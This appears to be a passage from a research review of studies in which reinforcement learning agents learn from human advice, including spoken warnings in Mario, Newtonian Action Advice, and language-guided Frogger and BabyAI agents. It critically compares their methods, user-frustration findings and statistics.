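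That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only four of the 44 prompted sentences were warnings. A program that labelled every sentence as advice would have been right 91% of the time. After the split, the filter still labelled three prompted sentences as warnings, but two of those labels were wrong, so it seems to have found only one of the four real warnings. In the free explanations, every sentence that the filter still labelled as a warning was one, so its remaining errors were warnings it mistook for advice.

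The rule makes this kind of error likely. In "If there's a coin behind you, don't go back for it", the first clause is neutral, so the rule would treat the sentence as advice however the network classified the second. Mistaking a warning for advice is also the more dangerous error, because the agent will at first do what the person told it not to do. The researchers also appear to have tested the splitting rule on the same sentences that led them to it, so it might do worse with new speakers.

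The researchers considered retraining the network on the language of the game, in which killing and shooting are routine. But they worried that people would then have to use the game's vocabulary, when the aim was to let them speak normally.

### Linking an action to an object

Even a correctly labelled sentence such as "jump on enemies" doesn't specify when the agent should jump. In *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2016) proposed having the agent try the action wherever it meets the object named in the advice, and learn from the results where the advice works.

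The method builds on object-focused Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a separate table of values for each type of object. An entry in the coin table depends on where the coin is relative to Mario, and not on everything else on the screen. The advice enters as follows:

1. Someone lists the advice as pairs of an object and an action, such as "coin, jump right".
2. When the agent first meets a coin in a particular position relative to Mario, it creates an entry for that position in the coin table and starts a counter.
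3. The entry also receives an indicator value for the advised action, which is much larger than any reward in the game. The agent normally chooses the action with the highest value, so it follows the advice unless it is exploring at random.
4. After each attempt, the agent updates the ordinary Q-value of the action it took. The indicator value stays the same and has no effect on this update.
5. After a fixed number of attempts in that position, such as 25, the agent removes the indicator value and relies on what it has learned.

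Mario jumps right 25 times when there is a coin to his upper right and 25 times when there is one to his lower left. He learns that the jump earns a reward in the first case but doesn't help in the second. The person can make a sweeping generalisation without stating the exceptions, because the agent finds them.

The counter applies to each position separately, so bad advice wastes a limited but considerable number of attempts. A coin appears in the agent's description of the situation only when it is in the 3-by-3 grid around Mario, so useless advice about coins might waste a few hundred attempts. Enemies are included anywhere on the screen, so the agent can try bad advice about them in many more positions. As with the temporary advice discussed earlier, the agent keeps exploring and can still learn the right values eventually.

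Mario often meets several objects at once. In the basic method, the agent takes the action with the highest value for any single object. Suppose a coin and an enemy are both to the right, and the person has advised walking right for coins and jumping right for enemies. Both actions have the same indicator value, so Mario may walk into the enemy.

To prevent this, Krening and colleagues introduced warnings and had the agent add up each action's indicator values across all the objects. In their example, the person also warns against moving left for coins and walking right for enemies. Advice has a value of 2,000, a warning −2,000, and anything the person didn't mention 0.

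| Action | Coin | Enemy | Total at first | Coin, learned | Enemy, learned | Total after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Walk right | 2,000 | −2,000 | 0 | 10 | −50 | −40 |
| Move left | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent jumps right both before and after learning, but its ranking of the other two actions changes. At first, moving left looks worst because the person warned against it and said nothing in its favour. Once the agent has gained experience, walking right looks worst because running into an enemy loses far more reward than missing a coin. The person never said which mistake was more serious, and the indicator values cannot represent that difference.

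This can cause trouble while the indicators are active. If there were three coins to the right instead of one, walking right would total 3 × 2,000 − 2,000 = 4,000, compared with 2,000 for jumping right. Mario would then walk into the enemy despite an explicit warning. He would stop after enough attempts, which is acceptable in a game but not in a task where the first collision does permanent damage.

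### What the agents learned

Krening and colleagues trained a separate agent with each participant's advice, as well as one agent with no advice and one with harmful advice. One of the researchers wrote the harmful advice to make the agent perform as badly as possible, for example by telling it to stand still while an enemy approaches.

The agents with people's advice earned more reward from the start. The benefit was clearest at chasms. After 400 trials, the agent with the best participant's advice fell into 16% of the chasms it met, compared with 34% for the agents with no advice or harmful advice. The agent with harmful advice learned more slowly at first but soon caught up with the one that had no advice.

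The 16% comes from the best of five advisers, so a designer shouldn't expect it from a typical adviser. The researchers also labelled advice "good", "mediocre" or "bad" by how much reward the agent earned with it, so comparing these groups can't show whether anyone could have recognised good advice beforehand.

More surprisingly, mediocre advice could do more lasting damage than harmful advice, as happened when there was a coin to Mario's upper right. Suppose the advised action is harmful and the agent has learned a value of −5 for it after 25 attempts, while untried actions are still at 0. The agent will try something else as soon as the indicator value disappears. If the advised action is mediocre and has a value of 5, it looks better than every untried action, and the agent will only discover a better one by exploring at random. The agent explored 80% of the time at the start, but this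 fell to 15% during training. Mario's momentum made better actions even harder to discover, because some moves only work if the agent repeats an action several times in a row, which rarely happens in random exploration.

The agent learned in which situations advice applies. One participant advised jumping to the right at speed to deal with Goombas, enemies that walk along the ground. The agent learned that this works when the Goomba is to the right at a medium distance, but not when it is directly overhead, because Mario then hits his head on it.

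Chasms remained difficult even with good advice because the researchers' description of the situation gave the agent neither Mario's speed nor whether he was in the air. A slow approach and a fast one therefore looked the same to the agent, although they need different jumps. This is the problem of merged states again, in this case caused by the designers. "Speed up before you jump" would have been sound advice, but the agent had no way to detect whether it had already sped up.

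Adding warnings roughly doubled the reward in the published example, which covers coins and one participant's advice. Krening and colleagues suggest that robots should ask people for warnings as well as advice. But the agent with warnings also summed values across objects, so part of the improvement may have come from considering several objects together. It is also unclear who supplied the warnings, because the form asked only for actions to take.

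### The missing link between speech and play

All of these agents learned from the answers on the form, where people had chosen from the researchers' lists of objects and actions. This avoided the problem of grounding, which the researchers left for future work. The participants' speech provided the data for the sentiment filter, but no agent learned from it. The study therefore tested two parts of a system separately, but not whether a person could improve an agent's play by talking freely.

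Speech would probably bring a smaller benefit. The five people's free explanations contained only 19 sentences in total that linked an object to an action. The filter would turn some warnings into advice. A program would also have to work out that a "pit" is a chasm and whether a "shell" counts as an enemy, and even the researchers couldn't always tell such things from what people said. The best result, on chasms, depended on a kind of advice that nobody gave in the free explanations.

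The form may be the more useful finding for a designer. It took little effort to fill in, it reminded people of things they had forgotten, and the answers needed no interpretation. But somebody has to know in advance which objects matter. People also filled in advice for every object on the form, including some they had never encountered in the game, even though the researchers had told them they could leave blanks.

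### Connecting sentiment to features

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, used sentiment more precisely and tested their system with live, unrestricted messages. In their online game, a learner has eight seconds to steer a robot to collect coloured shapes. Each shape is worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the teacher can see the values. After each round, the teacher sends chat messages.

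The researchers first had 104 pairs of people play ten rounds each. Teachers gave praise or criticism in 63% of rounds, described which objects were good or bad in 34%, and said what the learner should have done in only 6%. Some teachers sent irrelevant messages or hadn't understood the game, and the researchers kept these pairs in the data.

The program first decides which of these three types a message belongs to, and then connects its sentiment to the features it refers to. "Good job" refers to the objects the learner has just collected, "Top left would have been better" to the objects in that corner, and "The light-blue squares are high valued" to blue squares wherever they are. A sentiment tool gave this last message a score of 13. The program starts with an estimate of 0 for the value of blue squares, with a variance of 25, and treats the score as a measurement with a variance of 0.5.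 The new estimate is

25 / (25 + 0.5) × 13 = 12.7

so a single sentence is enough to change the program's mind almost completely.

A second version of the program also took neutral phrases like "pink circles" as praise and lowered its estimates for any features that the teacher didn't mention. In live games with 148 new teachers, divided among three programs, this version achieved 43% of the highest possible score on average, compared with 35% for the first version and 44% for human learners. Unlike the programs, the human learners also saw their scores.

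The assumption about omissions suits this game because the teacher sees all the objects and wants to point out the best ones. It would have failed badly with people's free explanations of Mario, where an agent would have concluded from the omission of chasms that they don't matter. The meaning of an omission seems to depend on whether the teacher is watching the agent play. A teacher who sees Mario fall into a chasm will probably mention it in the next message.

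The program had a much easier task than a reinforcement learner. It only had to infer what the objects were worth and then choose among 124 possible combinations of them, so it did not need to learn by trial and error. The researchers had also written lists of the words people might use for each color, shape and corner, which is practical for nine kinds of objects but not for most real tasks.

### Written descriptions as a starting policy

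Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, came closer to testing the whole process from words to reinforcement learning. They collected 400 descriptions from workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Half were about a simplified taxi task, in which the driver decides whether to look for passengers in the city, where there may be traffic, or in a village, where there may be a wait. The other half were about driving on a highway. The workers saw pictures and a description of the task but didn't try it themselves.

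A neural network learned to translate each description into a decision tree, such as "If the wait in the village is long, drive to the city." It produced exactly the right tree for 87% of the taxi descriptions and 81% of the highway descriptions. This did not require a large language model, and adding BERT, an earlier language model, to a similar network made the translations slightly worse.

The tree then became the agent's starting policy. To make it trainable, the researchers replaced each yes/no question with a probability. Suppose that the answer to "Is the wait long?" is yes with a probability of 0.8, that the "yes" branch recommends the city with a probability of 0.9, and that the "no" branch recommends it with a probability of 0.2. The agent then drives to the city with a probability of

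0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Reinforcement learning gradually adjusts all of these numbers, so the agent can correct a person's mistakes without starting from nothing.

In both tasks, an agent that began with a person's policy earned more reward early on and reached a higher maximum than an agent with a random tree or an ordinary neural network. However, the published comparison includes only the best of 15 to 25 human starting policies, so it shows that a lay person's description can help, but not that a typical one does.

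The workers were also less free in their descriptions than the Mario players. Each worker first had to build a decision tree from a short list of the agent's own conditions and actions, and then describe that tree in words. The researchers kept only the descriptions that accurately matched the tree. Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge that building the tree first encouraged people to write in a tree-like way. It also meant that the workers had seen the agent's vocabulary before they wrote, which Krening and colleagues had taken care to avoid.

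The system in *Interactive Explanations* (2021) allows less freedom of wording, since a player of Super Mario Bros. corrects the agent by filling in sentence templates. More recent studies have again collected free explanations, but for different purposes. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), 50 people wrote directions for finding treasure on a series of maps, and 150 people, rather than an artificial agent, navigated with such explanations. In *Language and Experience* (2025), Colas, Mills and colleagues gave players' free advice about video games to an artificial agent as well as to other people, but the agent relied on a large language model to interpret it.

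## Studies of what advising is like for the person

A learning curve plots an agent's reward against the number of games it has played. A simulated adviser gives the same advice in the thousandth game as in the first, but people lose patience and change what they say when the agent doesn't seem to follow their advice. Two methods with similar curves in simulation could therefore perform very differently with people.

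Asking people for too much can also discourage them. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research by Cakmak and Thomaz in which learning programs asked their teachers one question after another. Some teachers said they had stopped thinking or lost track of what they were teaching.

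### Advice that lasts for several steps

Krening designed Newtonian Action Advice to be less frustrating for the adviser. The name comes from a comparison with physics. A piece of advice pushes the agent in one direction, and "friction" later brings the push to an end. The method works as follows:

1. When the person says "right", the agent moves right immediately and stores "right" as the advice for its current state.
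2. It keeps moving right for S steps in total. On the way, it also stores "right" for every state that has no advice yet.
3. After S steps, it chooses its own actions again, except in states with stored advice, where it always follows the advice.
4. If the person says something new in a state, the new advice replaces the old.

The agent updates its values after every step, no matter who chose the action. A designer can calculate S from the number of seconds that should pass between pieces of advice, Δt, and the number of steps the agent takes per second, U:

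S = Δt × U

If the agent takes two steps per second and the adviser should need to speak only once every three seconds, S is 6. Krening suggests starting with a Δt of two to eight seconds, or 4 to 16 steps at this speed. The agent should follow advice for at least half a second, or the person may not notice its response. For an agent that takes ten steps per second, that means at least five steps.

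S can also be the number of actions between pieces of advice times the average length of an action. If the person names high-level actions one at a time and each takes eight steps on average, S is 8.

In the published pseudocode, step 2 can interfere with a correction. Suppose S is 5 and an adviser mistakenly says "left" in a corridor. The agent stores "left" for five squares. The adviser then says "right", and the agent walks back over the same squares, but it doesn't store the new advice there because those squares already have advice. After five steps it reaches the square where the mistake began, finds "left" and turns around again. The adviser can fix this by saying "right" again on that square, but it will look as if the agent ignored the first correction. Krening's prose description could also mean that the new advice replaces the old on every square, which would avoid the problem.

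### Simulated and spoken advice

Krening tested the method in Radiation World, a small grid in which the agent must find an injured person and take him to the exit without entering a radioactive area. With S set to 5, two pieces of advice from a simulated adviser, "down" and "right", were enough for the agent to take the shortest route from the first game onwards. It finished in 10 steps and earned 102 points every time.

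Another simulated adviser had a recommendation for every square but gave it at only 20% of steps, chosen at random. With this adviser, an agent that followed advice for five steps did better at first than one that followed it for a single step, but later did worse. The five-step agent kept following advice after it reached squares next to a wall, so it bumped into the wall repeatedly, often for many games before the adviser happened to correct it. Krening points out that a person who saw this would quickly say something, so a designer who relied on the simulation might have rejected a setting that suits people.

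In another simulation, policy shaping learned more slowly when it received critique at 98% of steps than Newtonian Action Advice did when it received advice at 20%. Krening calls the two inputs equivalent because both came from the same list of recommended moves. But the advice contained more information, since a critique of "wrong" rules out only one of the four directions.

For the experiment with people, Krening tried to recruit non-technical participants. The 24 participants were aged 18 to 62 and included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. None were machine-learning experts. Each person trained both agents by speaking to them, and half started with each agent. They stopped when the agent did what they wanted or when they no longer wanted to continue. They could criticise the policy-shaping agent in any words, and a sentiment filter sorted their comments into positive and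 negative. For the other agent, they used only "up", "down", "left" and "right".

After training each agent, participants rated it from 0 to 10. They found the agent that took advice significantly less frustrating (p = 0.005). They also thought it was more intelligent, responded faster, performed better and made clearer use of what they said. This agent earned more reward, finished in fewer steps and took less time to train. The number of comments people gave did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.26), though this doesn't prove the numbers were equal.

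The experiment can't show why people preferred one agent, because the two differed in several ways. One took instructions about the next move and always obeyed them. The other took judgements of past moves, passed them through a filter that could misread them, and treated them as uncertain evidence.

Feigh and Krening (2018), in *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, quote a participant who felt "powerless to direct future actions" when giving critique, especially when the agent was about to jump into the radioactive pit. Another didn't understand how the agent would use the critique, and a third wanted to give more complex advice. According to Krening, nobody mentioned reward or training time as a reason for frustration, although learning curves usually measure these.

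### Delayed and unreliable obedience

Feigh and Krening therefore ran a second experiment in which all the agents took spoken directions and differed only in how they followed them. Another 24 people with no machine-learning experience trained four agents each. One agent followed each piece of advice for one step, and another for five steps. A third waited two seconds before following advice, and a fourth followed it only some of the time. People found the five-step agent the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most frustrating. The five-step agent also earned more reward than the delayed and unreliable agents, with less advice.

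In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues repeated the comparison in a Minecraft maze that participants could only partly see. This time people gave directions with the arrow keys. In one experiment, 24 novices trained agents in a maze without hazards. In another, 30 novices trained agents in a maze where the attempt ended if the agent entered water.

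Participants rated the unreliable agent, which had a 60% chance of following each piece of advice, worst in both mazes. When they explained what had made an agent frustrating or easy to train, they most often mentioned whether it did as they said (67% of participants in the first maze and 50% in the second).

The delayed agent did much better than before. People rated it about as highly as the agents that obeyed immediately, and in the maze with water they found it the least frustrating of the four. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a short delay gives people time to decide on the next move when they can't see the whole task. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The delayed agent in the maze followed advice for one step instead of five, and people pressed keys instead of speaking.

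In the maze without water, people gave less advice to the agents they trained in the second half of the session, except to the unreliable one. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the decline to tiredness or loss of interest, though people may also have learned to use fewer instructions. In the maze with water, the effect of training order was not significant (p = 0.078).

The amount of advice people give can be a misleading measure of how much they like a method. People kept advising the unreliable agent because it so often failed to follow their advice, but they liked it least. Each experiment lasted only one session, so the results don't show whether frustration would stop people from using an agent again.

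### Obeying the person or maximising the reward

People dislike unreliable agents, which is a reason to have agents always follow human advice, as Newtonian Action Advice does. But an agent that always obeys may never find the best policy. In Radiation World, a third simulated adviser used four pieces of advice to keep the agent well away from the radiation. The agent finished in 12 steps and earned 100 points in every game, 2 fewer than the shortest route earns.

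Many people would prefer the longer route. The two scores suggest that the reward function subtracts a point for each step but nothing for walking right next to radiation. If an agent follows the advice at first but later switches to the shortest route, it earns more reward, but the person may feel that it has disregarded their instructions. Krening argues that the agent can drop the advice later if it is only meant to speed up learning, but should keep following it if it is meant to teach the agent to do the task the way the person wants.

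But people can also be wrong about the task. In the earlier example, a taxi that permanently obeyed the advice "Go north" kept hitting the edge of the grid. An agent using Newtonian Action Advice would do the same until the adviser noticed and gave different advice. Radiation World was a favourable test for this approach because participants could see the whole grid and, according to Feigh and Krening, usually knew the best solution.

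Krening suggests that an agent could sometimes ignore stored advice to explore, but warns that people find this frustrating. Other methods reduce the influence of advice over time. Bignold and colleagues describe an earlier method of theirs in which the agent keeps a person's rules and applies them to similar states, but gradually relies more on what it has learned unless the person gives new advice. If such an agent always obeys at first and multiplies its probability of obeying by 0.9 after each use, the probability falls to 59% after five uses, which is almost exactly the level that frustrated people in the maze experiments. People might tolerate a gradual decline better, especially if the agent is visibly improving, but the maze experiments did not test this because they kept the probability constant.

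An agent could also ask the person before it discards a piece of advice. This would leave the person in control, but an agent that asked too often would bore people, as the programs Cakmak and Thomaz studied did.

### Judging the last action or recommending the next

Krening's participants preferred recommending actions to judging them, but this doesn't show which kind of help they gave more accurately. Bignold and colleagues measured accuracy with 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. The task was Mountain Car, in which a car has to climb out of a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up. It has to roll back and forth to gain speed, and the best rule is to keep accelerating in the direction it is already moving.

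The researchers explained this solution to all the students beforehand. Ten students then judged the agent's last action by pressing a key for yes or no. A "yes" added 1 point to the agent's reward, which cancelled the point it lost on every step, and a "no" subtracted 1 more. The other ten recommended accelerating left or right, and the agent always took the recommended action. Students had half a second to respond at each step, though they could adjust this slightly, and they could also choose not to respond. They stopped when they thought the agent had learned the task or when they got tired.

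The students who recommended actions were almost twice as accurate as those who judged actions. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the judges can't have been right much more than half the time. They would have done about as well by pressing the keys at random, and policy shaping would learn nothing from such labels.

The judges knew the solution as well as the other group, so the problem was probably timing. Bignold and colleagues point out that if someone presses "right" a moment too late, the advice is usually still correct, because the car needs to accelerate in the same direction for many steps. But if someone presses "no" too late, the agent may already have switched actions, and the judgement applies to the new one. In a task where the best action changes at every step, late recommendations would often be wrong too. Even in Mountain Car, recommendations were least accurate in the middle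 of the valley, where the best direction changes.

On average, 66% of the judgements were positive. Bignold and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards praise because it is more than half, but it would be a bias only if fewer than 66% of the actions that students judged were correct, and the share of correct actions rises as an agent improves.

The evidence that people give more recommendations than judgements is weaker. Students who recommended actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps as students who judged them (p = 0.037). They also responded on nearly twice the share of the steps where they could have, but this difference is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set the threshold at 0.1146, citing the small number of participants. That threshold is exactly the p-value of another of their results,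 that students thought the agent followed recommendations better than judgements.

They also conclude that people were willing to help for longer when recommending actions. They base this on the number of steps with advice, not the minutes people spent. Most students in both groups said they were happy with the time they had spent, so the experiment doesn't show that one group was more patient.

### Demonstrating a task or correcting an agent

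Correcting an agent that already knows the task may take less effort than demonstrating the whole task. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) compares the two in a simulated airport, where five drones have to keep an enemy drone out of a restricted zone. In the first round, participants controlled all five drones by placing points on a map for them to fly to. In the second, a trained agent controlled the drones and participants stepped in when they thought it necessary. Each round took 30 to 40 minutes.

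After each round, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that measures workload on six scales, here from 1 to 21. They rated correcting the agent as significantly less mentally demanding, less rushed, less frustrating and less effortful than demonstrating, and thought they performed better when correcting. Physical demand did not differ significantly. The difference in mental demand was large. If each of the 11 ratings for demonstrating is paired with each of the 11 for correcting, demonstrating was rated more demanding in about 113 of the 121 pairs.

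Islam and colleagues recruited participants through mailing lists for computing science students and at partner companies, and 90% said they were familiar with AI and games, so they were not typical lay people. Most were new to the task, though, since 80% had no experience with drone control or defence. Thirty people agreed to take part, but only 11 both gave demonstrations and completed the survey. If people who found the work tiring were more likely to drop out, the ratings underestimate the workload.

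Everyone also demonstrated before correcting, so they had more practice by then. The agent they corrected could already do the task fairly well, which left them less to do. A person correcting an untrained agent might have to step in constantly, and could find this more tiring than controlling the drones directly.

Corrections were also more useful for training. The researchers trained new agents with 500 successful games that people had corrected, 500 that people had played in full, or 500 that a trained agent had played without correction. With the corrected games, an agent won more than 80% of the time after 1,000 training games, and it learned significantly better than agents trained with the other two kinds. The corrected games covered more of the airspace, which may explain the advantage. But the 1,000 games don't include the training of the agent that people corrected.

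## Experiments with scripted, pre-collected or simulated advice

A reinforcement learner may need days to learn a game that a person can explain in minutes, and researchers usually train it many times to separate the effect of the advice from luck. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) lists the practical problems with having people present throughout: they cost money and time, they differ from each other, and they get to know the game and the agent, so their advice in the tenth run is not comparable with their advice in the first. Many studies of advice in ordinary language therefore involve no lay person while the agent learns. The researchers write the advice themselves, reuse sentences that people wrote earlier, or have a program produce it.

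### From English to a rule for robot soccer

Early systems did not accept ordinary language. In work published in 1994, Maclin and Shavlik had the adviser write statements in a formal language, which a lay person would have had to learn first. The advice didn't have to be exact or complete, because the agent went on learning from reward. Maclin reported in 1995 that good advice could improve an agent's performance rapidly and that the agent recovered fairly quickly from poor advice.

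Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues describe this earlier work in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004) and set out to let people give such advice in English. Their task was keepaway, a part of simulated robot soccer. Three "keepers" try to keep the ball from two "takers" in a 20-metre square, and the episode ends when the takers get the ball or it leaves the square. The keepers earn a constant reward for every time step, so the value of an action is how long they can expect to keep the ball. The keeper with the ball either holds it or passes to a teammate.

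For the English part, the researchers used a formal language in which teams had written instructions for a robot soccer coaching competition in 2003. They took 500 of these statements and wrote an English translation of each. From such pairs, a program learned rules for turning phrases into pieces of the formal language. It handles "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10" as follows:

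1. "Player 2 has the ball" becomes a condition.
2. "Pass to player 10" becomes an action.
3. "Player 2 should", followed by that action, becomes a directive.
4. "If", the condition and the directive together become a complete rule.

The program translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly and got most of the others mostly right. A mostly correct translation can still be harmful. For example, one of the 500 statements forbids passing to the goalkeeper, and a translation that dropped only the "no" would recommend that pass.

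For the learning part, an "advice unit" checks the condition of every rule whenever a keeper has to choose. If a rule applies, the unit adds 2 to the value of an action the rule recommends, or subtracts 2 from one it advises against. Suppose the agent has learned that passing is worth 10 and holding 9. A rule in favour of holding raises 9 to 11, so the keeper holds. The learner treats this total as its estimate of the value of holding. If holding really is worth only 9, experience lowers the learned part to 7, and the keeper passes again. The agent has then unlearned the advice, although the rule still adds its 2 points.

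Kuhlmann and colleagues tested four rules, which they wrote in the formal language after watching the players make mistakes:

- Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres.
- Pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the field if no opponent is there.
- Pass to a teammate if no opponent is in the way.
- Don't pass along the edge of the field.

They compared five training runs with each rule to five without advice. With the first two rules, the keepers held the ball longer, though to the researchers' surprise they did not learn faster. The third rule helped less, and the fourth had no consistent benefit. The second rule may have helped partly because it uses the players' positions on the field, while the learner received only 13 distances and angles. Extra information can't explain the success of the first rule, because the distance to the nearest opponent was one of the 13.

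Combining rules usually worked less well than using one, but still better than no advice. Kuhlmann and colleagues suggest that conflicting rules cancelled each other out. If one rule adds 2 to the value of holding and another adds 2 to the value of passing, the ranking of the two actions stays the same.

The researchers tested the translator and the learner separately, so no English advice ever reached the soccer players. They also wrote the English themselves, basing it on statements by competitors who already knew the formal language. A lay coach would probably use less precise wording than "players 9, 10 or 11".

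### Sentences from a grammar

Kuhlmann's rules apply only to conditions someone has defined in advance, such as an open passing lane. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, instead trained a neural network to relate descriptions to situations. They wanted an agent to use explanations from one map of Frogger on maps it had never seen. A person would play on the first map and describe each move, for example "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me".

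The network is an encoder-decoder, a design common in machine translation. The encoder turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns these numbers into the contents of the 3-by-3 grid around the frog and the move the player made there. After training, the agent uses the network in every new situation:

1. For each stored sentence and each possible move, the network calculates how likely that sentence is to describe making that move in the frog's present surroundings.
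2. The agent selects the sentence with the highest result.
3. It uses the results for that sentence to give each move a probability.
4. It multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience, as in policy shaping, and rescales them.

In step 3, the probability of a move is proportional to e^(L/τ), where L is the logarithm of the network's result and τ sets how much weight the agent gives the advice. Suppose there are only two moves, "up" with L = −1 and "left" with L = −3. With τ = 0.5, "up" gets a probability of 0.98, and with τ = 10 it gets 0.55. The agent starts with a small τ and increases it during training, so the advice gradually loses its influence.

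In the experiment itself, programs did all the playing and describing. The researchers trained 1,000 agents to move forward by one row without being hit, and recorded their moves. A program then generated a sentence for each move, using a grammar built from things people had said to keep some of the variety of human language. To imitate unreliable teachers, the program used the right grammar rule 80% of the time in one set of sentences and 60% in another, and otherwise picked a rule at random. Without duplicates, the sets contained 1,433 and 1,497 examples respectively.

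The test maps had obstacles in 25%, 50% or 75% of spaces. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes when moves always worked, and for 25,000 when a different move replaced the chosen one 20% of the time. The agents with language did better than plain Q-learning on all the maps, and better than an agent that used the same recorded moves as positive feedback but had no sentences. On the 50% map with unreliable moves, only the agents with language settled on a policy by the end of training.

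Surprisingly, the less accurate teacher produced the better agent on two of the maps. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the network had memorised too much of the more accurate set and that the errors in the other set prevented this. The errors were also milder than they sound. Both sets used the same recorded moves, so a mistaken teacher attached the wrong description to a good move but never demonstrated a bad one. A real adviser might tell the frog to step in front of a car. (A short version of the paper, by Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018), gives 60% and 80% as the rates of incorrect feedback. This is probably a slip, since the longer paper consistently calls them rates of correct feedback.)

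Harrison and colleagues conclude that language supplied knowledge the agent could not get from the recorded moves alone. But the grammar generated each sentence from a recorded situation and move, so the sentences could add only the human habit of mentioning some details and not others. The agents with language also had a neural network that could generalise to similar surroundings, whereas the comparison agent apparently had none. A comparison with a network trained to predict the moves without sentences would have shown how much of the benefit came from the language.

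### Explanations that people wrote for another study

Harrison later worked on a system that replaced the grammar with human writing. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2021) used 1,935 examples from an earlier study in which Mechanical Turk workers had explained moves in Frogger. The earlier study was about how a program can explain its behaviour to people, so the workers were not trying to teach an agent, and they never saw the one that learned from their words.

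The agent saw the game as images instead of a grid. The system, called A3PS, has three parts:

- An advice generator, based on a method for captioning photographs, looks at the screen and writes a piece of advice.
- An advice-driven network reads this text, looks at the screen and scores each move.
- An experience-driven network learns from reward in the usual way.

The researchers trained the first two parts on 1,741 of the examples before the agent started to play. They removed common words such as "the" from the explanations, so the generator writes advice like "moved left get better position next move forward get around tunnel". The agent combines the two sets of scores as

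α × advice + (1 − α) × experience

and converts the result into probabilities. The weight α falls in steps, and after about 6,000 of the 10,500 episodes the agent relies on experience alone.

With rewards for progress along the way, A3PS soon learned to play reasonably well. The same learner without advice struggled for the first 3,000 episodes and took well over 4,000 to catch up. In the second experiment, the only rewards were 400 points for reaching the goal and −20 for dying. The unaided agent learned to avoid the penalty by not moving, while A3PS reached the goal and kept reaching it after the advice stopped.

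These explanations are better evidence about human language than sentences from a grammar, but the comparison with the unaided agent is weaker because the examples contain people's moves as well as their explanations, and the unaided agent had neither. Tasrin and colleagues didn't test an agent that learned from the moves alone, so imitation might explain much of the head start. They also don't report how many times they repeated the training.

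### Learning to understand advice before using it

In all three systems, the designers or a fixed set of examples determined what the advice meant. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, had the agent learn this by trial and error. Training proceeds in stages:

1. **Simple advice.** A coach gives instructions such as "go west" in easy tasks and rewards the agent for following them. For a four-legged robot in a maze, the reward depends on the angle between its movement and the right direction. If it should go north, it gets 1 for north, 0.71 for northeast and −1 for south.
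2. **Richer advice.** The coach guides the agent with simple advice while the system also records what the richer advice would have been, such as "open the blue door". A second policy learns to produce the same actions from the richer advice alone.
3. **New tasks.** The coach uses the richer advice to guide the agent through a task it doesn't know. A third policy imitates the successful attempts without receiving any advice.
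4. **Testing.** The agent performs the new task by itself.

The second stage is necessary because trial and error is too slow for some kinds of advice. The robot made little progress when it had to learn directly what a distant waypoint meant.

In nearly all the experiments, the coach was a program with access to the correct route. In the mazes, it gave directions and coordinates, not words. Only BabyAI, a grid world with doors, keys and coloured objects, had advice in language, which a script generated. An unsigned online reimplementation, also titled *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, describes the advice in the published code as "not rich at all" because most of it consists of two numbers.

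The conference version by Watkins and colleagues gives the following success rates for agents on new tasks. The advice consists of waypoints relative to the agent's position. A later version mentions a plotting error in an earlier one, so the exact values may have changed.

| Task | Taught with waypoints | Taught with demonstrations | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point, 6×6 maze | 99% | 87% | 27% |
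| Moving a point, 13×13 maze | 45% | 28% | 8% |
| Four-legged robot, 3×3 maze | 80% | Not possible | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, 7×10 maze | 0% | Not possible | 0% |
| BabyAI, first test task | 51% | 31% | 0% |
| BabyAI, fourth test task | 10% | 4% | 0% |

Advice worked best when the agent interpreted it well. Watkins and colleagues found that about half of the BabyAI policies for richer advice did poorly on the new tasks and needed extra training. They also point out that an agent may never learn the meaning of "open the door" if it only gets this advice when it is in front of a door, because it can then respond to the door and ignore the words. With much more training, the robot that learned only from reward succeeded almost every time in the smaller mazes, whereas the advised robot stopped improving earlier.

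Watkins and colleagues calculate that, for moving a point through a maze, advice was 8 times as efficient as demonstrations and over 20 times as efficient as reward. They counted each piece of advice, each demonstrated action and each reward as one unit of supervision. A demonstrated route of 40 steps therefore counts as 40 units, while five waypoints along the same route count as five. The count includes teaching the agent to understand the advice, and after four new mazes the units saved had made up for that teaching. But a waypoint can take longer to give than a key press, and a designer usually programs a reward once instead of entering a number at every step. The factor of 20 does not measure human time saved, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure treats very different kinds of effort as equal.

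They ran a small test with human coaches, all researchers at Berkeley, who each spent 30 minutes clicking on waypoints for agents that a script had already taught to follow waypoints. In BabyAI, with three coaches per condition, the results varied more than with demonstrations and were slightly worse on average. With two coaches, the four-legged robot did about as well as one trained on a scripted reward with far more units of supervision. Several coaches complained that the interface took some getting used to.

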